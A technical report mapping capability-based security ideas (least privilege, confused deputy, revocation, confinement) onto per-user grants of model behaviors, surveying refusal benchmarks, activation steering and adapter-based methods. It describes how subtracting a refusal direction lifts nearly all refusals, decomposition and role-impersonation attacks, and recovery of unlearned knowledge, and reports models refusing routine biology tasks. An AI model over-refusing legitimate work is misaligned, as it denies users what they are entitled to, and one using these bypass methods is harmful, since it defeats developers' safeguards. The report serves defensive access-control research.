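# Model behaviors as capabilities granted under least privilege

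## What capability-based security requires

In capability-based security, a program can use a file, a device or another program only if it holds a capability, which is an unforgeable reference to that resource. The capability both names the resource and authorizes the holder to use it. A program without a capability for the payroll file can't open it, even if the program has the file's name and an administrator is running it. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when many people first began to share one computer, and several operating systems and programming languages still use it.

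AI developers have a problem that looks similar. A language model may be able to answer expert questions about viruses or write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. A developer may want to give only a vaccine laboratory the virology answers and only a security firm the exploits. Each of these is a behavior, meaning a kind of output or action that whoever deploys the model may want to allow for some users and deny to others. Whether a developer could grant behaviors the way an operating system grants access to files depends on what a permission is required to do, and the designers of capability systems set strict requirements.

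AI papers use "capability" to mean what a model can do. From here on, this report uses the word only in its security sense and calls what a model can do its "ability". For example, a model can have the ability to write exploits while a given user holds no capability for obtaining them.

### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. The best known, least privilege, is that each program and each user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that least privilege limits the damage from errors, though it doesn't prevent them, and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

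Ordinary computers give programs far more authority than they need. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and perhaps save its state to one file. On the common operating systems of the time, it could do anything its user could, including search the user's email and sell the interesting parts, without breaking any of the system's rules.

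Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a condition listed by the designer permits it. This is safer because an error in a rule that grants access usually shuts out a legitimate user, who complains, while an error in a rule that forbids access tends to let somebody in, and nobody complains. Language models start from the unsafe default, because training gives a model a broad mix of abilities and developers then try to work out what it should refuse.

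Two more of the eight principles apply to any attempt to control a model. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access, and to recheck any saved results when permissions change. Open design requires the mechanism to stay secure even when attackers know how it works, as long as the keys are secret. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight more as warnings than as rules, because preventing every unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it would require anticipating every threat.

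### The confused deputy

Access-control lists are the usual way to put such principles into practice. Each list is stored with a resource and records which identities may use it and how. For example, one employee may read a file, while another may also write to it. When a request arrives, the system identifies who made it and checks the list to decide whether to allow it.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a security failure, lightly altered from a real case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in that directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file, which was also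 in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

It is hard to say what the compiler should have checked. It couldn't refuse names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. Refusing everything in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to that directory, which didn't exist yet when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing the billing file by name would have protected only one of several sensitive files, and someone would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare's engineers then added a system call that let a program choose between its own permission and its user's, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of permission. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s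 and "or"s.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. The user supplied the file's name, Tymshare supplied the permission, and the operating system combined them. Capabilities prevent this combination. The compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the debugging output. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for that file to give, so the compiler doesn't need to check the user's permission.

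*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through. An example from Miller and Shapiro uses two Unix commands to contrast ambient authority with access passed explicitly. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two file names, and to open the files it must run with all of its user's access to the file system. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes the program a connection to each. Both commands make the same copy, but `cat` could do so with no other access.

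Removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but doesn't guarantee it. Miller and colleagues pointed out that a program that tries every capability it holds until one works can still use the wrong one. Hardy also warned that systems that added capabilities on top of older mechanisms sometimes suffered more from the drawbacks of both than they gained.

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that removing a name from an access-control list stops that person's later attempts at access, and that reading the list shows who has access. Revoking access and checking who has it are both harder with capabilities, and much of the later argument over capabilities has been about these two difficulties.

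### From capability lists to object references

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for the supervisor, or core, of an operating system. Henry Levy described the design in *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of his 1984 book on capability-based machines. Each running process has a list of capabilities, each of which identifies an object and the rights that go with it, such as "read" or "read and write". The process uses a capability by giving its position in the list. A process can also create a subordinate process, which starts with an empty list. The parent can copy into that list only capabilities that it already holds. Dennis and Van Horn intended this to help with debugging, since a programmer could run a faulty procedure without letting it destroy anything valuable.

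The object-capability model carries the same idea down to the individual parts of a program. An object here is a bundle of code and stored state, and it can affect other objects only by sending messages along references it holds. The references are the capabilities. An object A can come to hold a reference to an object B in four ways:

- Initial conditions: A already has the reference when the system starts.
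- Parenthood: A creates B, and at that moment holds the only reference to it.
- Endowment: whatever creates A gives it the reference at birth, out of the references the creator already holds.
- Introduction: a third object that holds references to both A and B sends A a message containing the reference to B.

Miller and Shapiro summarized this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of objects with no path between them can never acquire one, because no object can reach both groups. An engineer can therefore trace references to set an upper limit on what an untrusted component could reach, without reading the component's code. The limit holds only if the language allows no other way to reach an object. C++ doesn't meet this condition, because a programmer can turn an ordinary number into a pointer and so create a reference the program was never given.

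### Unforgeability and attenuation

Unforgeability means that the only way to get a valid permission is to receive it from someone who holds or issues it. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the classic mechanism, the protected reference, with a machine that adds one extra bit to every word of memory. If the bit is on, the word is a capability. Only a special instruction can turn the bit on, and every ordinary write turns it off. If a program computes a capability's exact digits and writes them to memory, the result is therefore an ordinary number that grants no access.

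The trusted computing base of a security claim is the hardware, software and people that must work correctly for the claim to hold. In this example, it is the processor and the supervisor, which protect those bits. Anyone who can alter either of them can create capabilities at will.

Some systems use long secret numbers instead of protected references. Each number acts as a bearer token, a credential that anyone with a copy can use. The numbers may be infeasible to guess, but they are easy to copy, so they protect access only while they stay secret.

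Attenuation is deriving a weaker permission from a stronger one, with no way for the result to exceed the original. Early machines did it with the rights attached to each capability. The University of Chicago's Magic Number Machine, an ambitious project of the late 1960s that its builders never finished, had an operation that produced a new version of a capability with reduced access rights. The more flexible mechanism is a restricting proxy, an object that stands in front of the real one and forwards only some requests. Dimoulas, Moore and colleagues, in *Declarative Policies for Capability Control*, gave the example of a web page with two plug-ins, a to-do list and a manager for conference deadlines. Both need the browser's local storage, and neither should touch the other's entries. So the page gives each plug-in a small object that can store, fetch and delete, and that puts a fixed prefix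 in front of every key. The to-do list can't reach an entry outside its own prefix because it has no way to name one. (Macaroons, a type of web credential, get a similar effect with cryptography.)

The guarantee in this example depends on the proxy's code and on any other code that holds the full storage reference and might pass it to a plug-in. The deadline manager also displays third-party advertisements, and the advertising component may influence what the manager writes to the storage even though the component holds no reference to it. Miller and Shapiro distinguished permission, which is what a program may do directly, from authority, which includes the effects it can cause through other programs. One can verify how a proxy reduces permission by reading a few lines of code, but one has to understand how the neighboring programs behave to know how much authority remains.

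### Revocation

Revocation means withdrawing a permission after granting it, so that later uses fail. This looked like the weak point of capabilities from early on. Saltzer and Schroeder imagined a user, Doe, who gives another user, Smith, a capability for a region of memory and then realizes that the memory contains confidential information. Smith has stored a copy of the capability somewhere and may have passed more copies to people Doe doesn't know. Almost the only thing Doe can do is destroy the memory itself, which also takes it away from everyone who was using it properly.

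A capability system can revoke access by using a forwarder that can be switched off, which David Redell described in 1974. Miller and colleagues used this technique to refute the belief, widely accepted among security researchers by 2001, that capabilities can't be revoked. Suppose Doe wants to give Smith revocable access to an object. Doe creates a forwarder that passes every message to the object, gives Smith a reference to the forwarder, and keeps a switch that disables it. If Smith shares the reference, the recipients also get access only through the forwarder, so Doe can stop every copy from working at once. Miller and colleagues conceded that the old belief was correct in the narrow sense that Smith still holds a capability, but the forwarder it leads to no longer does anything.

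The reply succeeds only if Doe sets up the forwarder before sharing anything and the object behind it never hands out a direct reference to itself. Miller and Shapiro stated this second assumption explicitly for their own version. The forwarder also does little to show who holds copies, as Saltzer and Schroeder had already noted when they discussed Redell's scheme. It stops only future use, so Smith keeps any information already read.

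### Confinement

Confinement means preventing whoever uses a permission from leaking it, or anything obtained through it, to others. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a program that somebody else wrote. The program needs the customer's data to do its work, and the problem is how the customer can be sure it won't pass that data to the program's owner.

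Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data to a file in the directory of the program's owner, or sending a message. Less obviously, the program can encode a few bits in the amount of the bill, since its owner receives a copy. It can open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same file. It can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and an accomplice can read the message from how slowly the machine runs. Lampson called this last sort covert channels, meaning channels that nobody intended for communication at all. With a suitable code, any effect, however faint, will get the message through.

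Total isolation would stop all these leaks, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. He proposed two rules instead. A confined program may call only programs that are themselves confined or trusted, and the customer must determine everything the program feeds into the bill, the machine's load and similar channels. The supervisor might have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk traffic to enforce the second rule. Where that is too inefficient, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out that a covert channel is typically a side effect of the trusted computing base working properly, so fixing bugs in that software won't remove the problem.

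Critics argued that capability systems couldn't enforce even basic restrictions. In 1984 W. E. Boebert described a machine with a secret level and a public level, where secret programs may read public memory but must not write to it. If a public program stores its capability for writing to public memory there, a secret program can read that capability and use it to copy secrets to the public level.

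Miller and colleagues replied that the attack works only if a program can send capabilities wherever it can send data. Nearly all capability systems distinguish the two, so a designer can let data cross between levels while blocking capabilities. A program in such a system also needs a reference to the recipient before it can pass a capability. They cited a formal verification that controlling the two kinds of transfer separately is enough for confinement. They accepted Boebert's result for systems that don't distinguish data from capabilities, as is naturally the case when the permission is a string of characters.

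The reply refutes the claim about references but does not address Lampson's harder channels, and Miller and Shapiro said openly that they were setting covert channels aside. Data is a further limit, because access to it in their model is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited." A program that can work out a number, even somebody's private key, has it. This matters a good deal for language models, because most of what a user gets from one is data.

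### What there is to control in a model

A language model consists mostly of weights, often billions of numbers, which are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model runs. The model converts incoming text to numbers and passes them through many layers of weights, producing intermediate values, called activations, that are specific to that run. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples, that adjusts the weights to change the model's behavior. Using a low-rank adapter for this takes less computing power and memory. The developer leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) adds 131,072, less than 1 percent as many. The developer can keep the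 adapter in a separate file and attach or remove it at will.

Hardy, Lampson and the others were writing about files and programs, so extending their tests to a model's behaviors is an analogy, and it has a weak spot. A file is a separate object with a definite boundary. Nobody stores virology in one block of weights and cookery in another, and it isn't obvious what a capability for virology would refer to. The analogy is still worth pressing, because the four properties turn into questions that one can put to any control, whether it acts on activations, on weights or on the service around the model:

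- Who can create the permission? If a user can produce it by finding the right words, or by editing a file, it is forgeable.
- Can it only shrink? A laboratory that passes part of its access to a student, or to an AI agent acting for it, should be able to pass on less than it has and never more.
- Can somebody withdraw it, and does the withdrawal reach every copy?
- What escapes through its use? An authorized user can forward an answer to anyone, and an exploit works just as well for the person who receives it second-hand.

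## Deciding which behavior to grant, and to whom

Granting a behavior starts with writing it down as a permission. This is harder than writing a permission for a file, because a behavior has no definite boundary. "Answering expert virology questions" covers an open-ended set of requests and answers, so something has to decide whether each new request belongs to the set.

Developers differ in which behaviors they grant, and one developer may grant different behaviors to different models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a routine laboratory question about using saponin and an enzyme to break open human cells in clinical samples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, while the earlier Opus 5 and four models with published weights answered. In one week, an Opus model refused to explain what a k-mer is (a short stretch of genetic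 sequence) but discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. By contrast, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had recently cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 percent, though it still barred work such as virology and toxicology.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 52 models disagree about what to refuse. Fifteen experts wrote 542 biology prompts, including 398 that they thought a model should refuse to answer for the general public. The most permissive model refused 5.6 percent of the 398, and the strictest refused 96.4 percent. Only 10 prompts drew consistent refusals from every model. Much of this spread probably comes from how much effort each developer puts into refusals, but the experts also described the threshold of risk as "a gradient, not a solid line".

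### Sorting requests for one user

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PALETTE*, gave a formal way to write down what one user may obtain, as the basis for a method of relaxing a model's refusals. Let X be the set of all possible requests, R_G the requests that the general safety rules permit, and R_U the requests that are legitimate for a particular user. Every request then falls into one of three sets:

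- Safe requests are in both R_G and R_U.
- Allowed requests are in R_U but not in R_G. The general rules forbid them, but this user has a legitimate reason to make them.
- Disallowed requests are everything outside R_U.

The model should comply if a request is in R_U and refuse otherwise. Tan and colleagues used the example of a vaccine researcher developing diagnostics for Nipah virus. A question about how vaccines work is safe. A question about a particular Nipah isolate (a sample of the virus separated out in a laboratory) might be dangerous to answer if a layperson asks, but it is allowed for the researcher. To extend the example, the model should refuse the researcher's requests for a software exploit or for help making Nipah spread more easily, because neither is part of the researcher's work. The disallowed set can also include requests that the general rules permit. One test profile,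 for a publisher in the Arab world, rules out otherwise harmless topics such as pork and alcohol.

The grant is only the middle set, what R_U contains beyond R_G, so it changes whenever the general rules change, even if nobody edits the grant. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the 398 prompts had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, and GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 percent. An exemption based on the refusals in May would have covered a different set of requests by July.

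The partition also takes R_U as given. In practice, Tan and colleagues' method learns R_U from examples of allowed and disallowed requests. They warned that incomplete examples can cause the model to comply with related requests that nobody authorized. They also assumed the user's authorization was already verified.

Another difficulty is that the partition sorts requests one at a time. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) discusses decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a plainly harmful request into ordinary-looking ones. A model would refuse to explain how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection, but it might well answer a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A patient attacker could piece together the refused explanation from many such answers. Sorting requests individually will not prevent this unless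 it also restricts the ordinary-looking ones.

### Hard limits and the need for context

Some behaviors may be too dangerous to grant to anyone. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should treat hard limits on a model's abilities as a separate goal from alignment, which aims to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context, since an answer appropriate in a classroom may be illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. The paper's example of something to limit in every context is detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, which it would deny to everyone.

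They sorted the available controls into three layers:

- Data: the developer chooses what the model learns from, for example by filtering dangerous papers out of the training set.
- Learning: the developer changes the model's weights or activations, for example by training it to refuse.
- System: the developer puts checks around the running model, on its inputs, its outputs and the actions it takes.

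Siddiqui and colleagues wanted developers to combine all three because each fails differently. A data filter fails unless it finds nearly every relevant document. Further training can undo a learned refusal, and anyone who runs their own copy of the weights can leave out the outer checks.

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned model, which would refuse harmful requests anyway, should have separate limits as a backstop, because a control that responds to context can be fooled about context. This is a good argument for limits on capabilities nobody should have, but it helps much less with virology, where the same knowledge serves vaccine development and the synthesis of pathogens. The paper lists dual-use knowledge as an open problem for this reason. Whoever issues grants has to rely on context, because a grant, unlike a hard limit, depends on who is asking and why.

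The context therefore has to come from a source the user can't fake. Wybitul pointed out that anyone can type a false job title into a chat, and proposed relying on identity checks, institutional affiliations and government certificates instead. Marshall and colleagues built this into their three tiers. Models would answer benign biology questions for everyone, answer dual-use research questions for verified researchers, and refuse to give general users the most dangerous material. Specially vetted biosecurity researchers could get access even to the top tier to test what a model can still do, so a limit meant to be absolute may in practice become a permission granted to very few people.

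A credential shows who somebody is and perhaps what they are trained to do, but not why they want the answer. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. A grant may also go to an institution. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), for example, offers a life-sciences model to "eligible organizations". Least privilege would require the grant to specify which of the organization's people and projects it covers.

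### Suppression and removal

Siddiqui and colleagues also distinguished two ways of keeping a behavior from users: suppression, which leaves the ability in the model but stops it from showing in normal use, and removal, which erases the ability so that no prompt or tampering can bring it out. Refusal training mostly suppresses, as does changing a model's activations, which leaves its weights unchanged. Filtering the training data aims at removal, as does unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something. But researchers have repeatedly recovered knowledge from models that had supposedly unlearned it. Testing cannot easily distinguish suppression from removal, because a model that fails to show an ability may still have it.

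Some critics think removal is futile because knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove one part without damaging the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues accepted that perfect removal is difficult but argued that making an ability harder to recover still stops most realistic attackers.

More basically, a developer can't grant a behavior it has removed. If the developer erased virology from its only model, the vaccine laboratory couldn't get virology answers either. A behavior that only some users may access must remain somewhere in the system, behind a control that blocks everyone else. Because the behavior remains, an attacker can try to recover it. If all users share one model with a suppressed ability, a prompt that defeats the suppression gives unauthorized users access. Removal suits the hard limits, which cover behaviors no user is authorized to access.

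A provider could serve the public a model that never learned virology and serve a laboratory one that did. Wybitul judged this approach robust but impractical, since a provider might have to train and maintain dozens of variants. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposed approximating it with a single model whose modules the provider can switch off. An ability in a disabled module is close to removed for members of the public, who can't reach the switch, but it is only suppressed for the provider, who can turn it back on. Everything that controls the switch therefore belongs to the trusted computing base.

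### Where virology shades into danger

Even a developer that knows whom to trust has to separate hazardous questions from the harmless ones close to them. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, measured how close the two are inside a model. They used versions of Qwen2.5-14B that they had trained to refuse hazardous questions. The hazardous questions came from WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, and the harmless ones came from the virology part of MMLU, a broad academic exam.

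For each question, the researchers recorded the activations just before the model's response, at a point 95 percent of the way through the model's layers. They reduced the resulting 5,120 numbers per question to the two dimensions that captured the most variation, then outlined the region that held 90 percent of the hazardous questions. That region also contained 43 percent of the benign virology questions (about 71 of 166). A rule that refused everything in the region would therefore refuse a large share of ordinary virology questions from users who need no special permission to ask them.

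The figure comes from one model, and reducing thousands of dimensions to two can make separate groups appear to overlap. The labels are also crude, because a question counts as hazardous based on the test it came from. Even with the overlap, a usable line between hazardous and benign questions is possible, since Lee and colleagues' training method left the model answering most of the benign ones. They acknowledge, though, that the line differs from one deployment to another.

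The wording of a request is an even worse guide. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task, which resembled work on antivenoms, called for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin. One hazardous task was to help produce a protein described only in an attached file, and an agent had to analyze the sequence to discover that the protein was toxic.

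Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. The two rates were strongly correlated (0.91), which suggests that vocabulary triggered the refusals. The hazardous tasks were deliberately worded to avoid obvious warning words, which made them harder to catch than a careless attacker's requests, but a careful attacker would avoid those words too.

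### Choosing the unit of the grant

A developer can write the vaccine laboratory's permission in several different units, and some are much easier than others to name and to check.

| Unit | Example for the laboratory | What names it | What a check must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Answers about Nipah virus | A subject heading or a list of organisms | Whether the request or answer falls under the heading |
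| Task | Help designing a diagnostic test | A description of the work and its purpose | What the user is trying to do |
| Tool | Use of a protein-design program | The program's own identifier | Whether this user may call that program |
| Refusal exemption | No refusals on virology requests | Examples of requests, set against the current refusals | Whether refusals stop there and continue elsewhere |
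| Parameter group | The virology module switched on | The module's position in the model | Whether the switch is on |

None of the papers compares all five, so the ranking that follows is an inference from their separate results.

Topics can be defined exactly only at the level of organisms and compounds. *RefusalBench* (2026) identifies high-risk biology from public sources: the official select-agent list, the Australia Group's export-control list, and biosafety levels of 3 or above. Anyone can check whether Nipah is on a list, but the list doesn't show which knowledge about Nipah is dangerous. Wybitul suggested splitting work with a dangerous pathogen into parts, such as procurement, cultivation, purification and use of specialized equipment, and rating each part separately. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, because its schedules cover precursors as well as weapons. Smaller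 parts also fit least privilege better, since a laboratory that already has its samples doesn't need advice on procurement.

Tasks are closer to what a grant is for, but they depend on purpose. *RefusalBench* puts a prompt in its should-refuse set only if it involves a high-risk source, states a harmful aim, asks for actionable output, lacks any defensive or medical framing, and is specific enough for independent reviewers to agree on it. Reviewer agreement is a good test of whether someone has named a behavior precisely. The framing criterion would be a weak access check, though, because a user could get around it by adding a sentence about vaccines.

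Tools are the nearest thing to Hardy's files. A banking interface has a name and a boundary, and software outside the model can block a call to it whatever the model produces. Siddiqui and colleagues noted that such controls can sometimes give deterministic guarantees, which training can't. Access to an input channel can be controlled just as exactly. In *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) argued that least privilege should decide whether a model receives raw audio or only a transcript. They played GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 43 synthetic voices speaking the same sentence, and asked whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 65 percent of the male voices and 35 percent of the female voices. Other versions of the test showed less bias or none, but a model that receives only a transcript can't respond to the voice at all. Tool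 controls help the vaccine laboratory less, because it mostly wants text, and a model can write a virology answer without calling any tool.

A refusal exemption is probably the weakest of the five, because it restricts access only where the model's refusals work. Marshall and colleagues found that most models answered every prompt on one theme, left unnamed for safety, in their most dangerous tier. An exemption for that theme would add nothing, since every user of those models already has the behavior. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults are meant to prevent this failure.

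In Roland and colleagues' design, each module is a group of parameters that is either on or off, and the provider can read its state directly. The contents of the virology module are less exact, because they depend on which training documents somebody labeled as virology. Roland and colleagues also warned that clean separation may be impossible when a restricted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one. Even after confirming that the virology module is off, a provider has to test the rest of the model to find out how much virology knowledge remains.

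## Enforcing a grant by editing activations

Once a provider has decided what the vaccine laboratory may obtain, it needs a way to make the model treat the laboratory's requests differently from everyone else's. One option is activation steering, which changes the model's activations while it handles a request and leaves the stored weights alone. Steering takes little compute, and the provider can switch it on for one request and off for the next. It can also directly affect whether the model refuses, so it is an obvious candidate for implementing a refusal exemption.

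### Finding a direction and adding it

The usual recipe needs two sets of prompts that differ in the behavior the developer wants to control. For refusal, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, used 128 requests paired with refusals and 128 paired with helpful answers. The steps are:

1. Run the model on every prompt and record the activations at one layer, at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt.
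2. Average the activations for the refused requests and, separately, for the answered ones.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result, v, is a list of numbers that points from answering toward refusing.
4. In later runs, replace the activation h at that layer with h' = h + a·v, where a sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers. If the refused requests average (5, 2) and the answered ones (1, 2), then v is (4, 0). A new request with the activation (4.5, 3) is close to the refused group. Setting a to −1 moves the activation to (0.5, 3), near the answered group, and the remaining layers use this new value. A positive a moves a request toward refusal. The arithmetic is the same for real layers, which produce thousands of numbers.

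Researchers call this kind of vector a refusal direction. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction controls much of a chat model's refusal, though later work has found several. Developers compute a candidate for every layer and token position and keep the one that controls refusal best on a separate set of prompts.

The choice of examples matters a good deal. Bodin and colleagues built seven vectors for Tülu-3-8B, a model with public training data, each from a different safety dataset. They measured how often a vector could make the model answer harmful requests it had refused, and refuse harmless ones it had answered. Averaged over the two, the best vector succeeded 99 percent of the time and the worst 73 percent. (The measure is generous, because a prompt counts if any of the tested strengths worked.)

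A provider could therefore subtract only the refusal direction whenever the vaccine laboratory sends a request, but this would lift far more than the refusals on virology, much as an administrator's password opens more than one file. Tan and colleagues tried the refusal direction alone on a Llama model, aiming to permit only hate speech. Refusal rates in all five of their categories, including violence and illegal activity, fell from about 99 percent or more to below 5 percent.

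### Editing only when a condition holds

In 2024, Bruce Lee and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering (CAST), which edits a model's activations only when a request meets a chosen condition, such as being about chemistry. As the model processes the request, the software compares the model's activations with a stored pattern for that condition and applies the edit if they are similar enough. A provider could pair a chemistry condition with an edit that lowers refusal, and enable the pair only for verified chemists.

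The condition identifies only the subject of a request, so the provider still has to check separately who sent it. The comparison also has to distinguish chemistry from related subjects, which may be as hard as separating hazardous from harmless virology was in Qwen2.5-14B. Tan and colleagues argue that CAST tends to respond to superficial cues such as keywords. They were promoting a rival method, but their measurements support the claim.

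### Stored anchors for each permission

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made the user's permission part of the test. It considered a company where several departments share one model and the correct answer to a question depends on who asks. Its 11,000 synthetic questions had separate reference answers for human resources, finance, legal, sales, and research and development.

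They noticed that activations for the same question formed a separate cluster for each permission, most clearly in the middle layers. For each permission p and each chosen layer l, they stored the average activation from a small labeled sample, which they called an anchor, c. When a user sends a question, the software computes a risk score:

S = Σ w_l · ‖h_l − c_{p,l}‖

This is the distance between the current activation and the anchor for the user's permission, weighted by the importance of each layer and added up. Two thresholds then determine what happens:

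- Proceed: the score is at or below the lower threshold, and the model answers without any edit.
- Steer: the score is between the thresholds, and the software moves the activation toward the user's anchor and away from the anchors of permissions the user lacks.
- Refuse: the score is above the upper threshold, and the software ends the answer with a refusal.

In the middle case, the edit is h' = h + α(c_p − h) − β Σ(c_j − h), where j runs over the permissions the user doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02. Without the small β term, the edit would move the activation 60 percent of the way to the user's anchor, c_p. They set the lower threshold so that 95 percent of authorized requests in a validation set fell below it, which means about one legitimate request in 20 gets steered or refused.

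The tests used three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. With an ordinary prompt, 89–92 percent of attacks in which a user pretended to have another role succeeded. Writing the access rules into the model's instructions cut this to 28–31 percent, and the anchors cut it to 8–10 percent. Answers took 10–25 percent longer.

This is a large improvement on written instructions, but it is still weak by the standards of access control, since an impostor who can try a dozen prompts will probably get through. The measure of ordinary violations may also miss some, because it counts restricted terms in the output, and an answer can reveal a secret without them. Zhang and colleagues considered only single questions and acknowledged that a user could accumulate information over a conversation.

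### Storing the edit in an adapter

Tan and colleagues' method, Palette, starts with an activation edit and ends with a small adapter. It has three stages.

The first is a search for a direction. Palette collects many candidate refusal directions and tests the effect of subtracting each one. For requests the user should be able to make, it computes P_A, the average probability that the model's first token is not a typical start to a refusal. P_D is the same quantity for requests that should stay forbidden. Palette looks for a high value of αP_A − (1 − α)P_D, with α set to 0.5 so that allowing the right domain and refusing the others count equally. It also measures how much each candidate changes the model's output on safe requests, and picks one that balances a high score with a small change.

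The second stage trains the adapter to make the edit by itself. The training target is h − yλr, where h is the ordinary activation, r is the chosen direction, λ is the strength of the edit, and y is 1 for requests in the permitted domain and 0 for all others. If the permitted domain is chemistry, the adapter learns to shift the activation for chemistry questions and to reproduce the original activation for other requests. Tan and colleagues also look for forbidden requests that a first version of the adapter unlocks, and train on those. The whole process took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card for a model with 7 billion parameters.

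In the third stage, the provider combines adapters for different domains by adding them to the same weights. A user cleared for chemistry and cybersecurity gets W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, with no further training. The provider keeps the adapters on its own servers and loads the ones that match each user's authorization. The adapters are removable changes to the weights rather than activation edits, though their effect comes from an activation edit.

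### Can a narrow grant stay narrow?

The bare refusal direction unlocks everything, so a chemistry-only grant should use a narrower version of it. Tan and colleagues came close to testing this. They took 590 questions on chemistry, biology and cybersecurity from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, removed the multiple-choice options, and measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused when they permitted only one domain. The last column covers five general kinds of harm, such as violence and hate speech.

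| Domain permitted | Method | Chemistry refused | Biology refused | Cybersecurity refused | General harm refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unedited model | 0.964 | 0.933 | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Chemistry | CAST | 0.225 | 0.461 | 0.496 | 0.791 |
| Chemistry | Palette | 0.072 | 0.752 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Biology | CAST | 0.348 | 0.359 | 0.410 | 0.739 |
| Biology | Palette | 0.877 | 0.101 | 0.975 | 0.954 |
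| Cybersecurity | CAST | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.041 | 0.718 |
| Cybersecurity | Palette | 0.935 | 0.854 | 0.029 | 0.852 |

CAST failed this test badly. Permitting only cybersecurity cut the refusal rate on chemistry from 0.964 to 0.022, which is lower than the rate on cybersecurity. It also unlocked chemistry more thoroughly than CAST's chemistry grant did. The answers were useful, too. With the cybersecurity grant, the model answered 54 percent of the chemistry questions and 64 percent of the biology questions correctly.

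Palette was much better at confining grants. Its cybersecurity grant left the chemistry refusal rate at 0.935, and across all the domains a grant was supposed to leave closed, the model answered correctly 7 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent under CAST. But some grants still spread to neighboring domains. Permitting chemistry lowered the refusal rate on biology from 0.933 to 0.752 and raised correct biology answers from 5 to 18 percent. In a model that also handles images, a grant for illegal activity cut the refusal rate on physical harm from 1.0 to 0.62.

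These figures probably overstate Palette's performance somewhat, because its training examples came from the same benchmark as the test questions and nobody was trying to exploit gaps in those examples. Such gaps also weaken refusals outside the grant. When Tan and colleagues skipped the extra training on wrongly unlocked requests, an adapter for hate speech left disinformation refusals at 0.632, compared with 0.857 for the full method and 0.989 for the unedited model.

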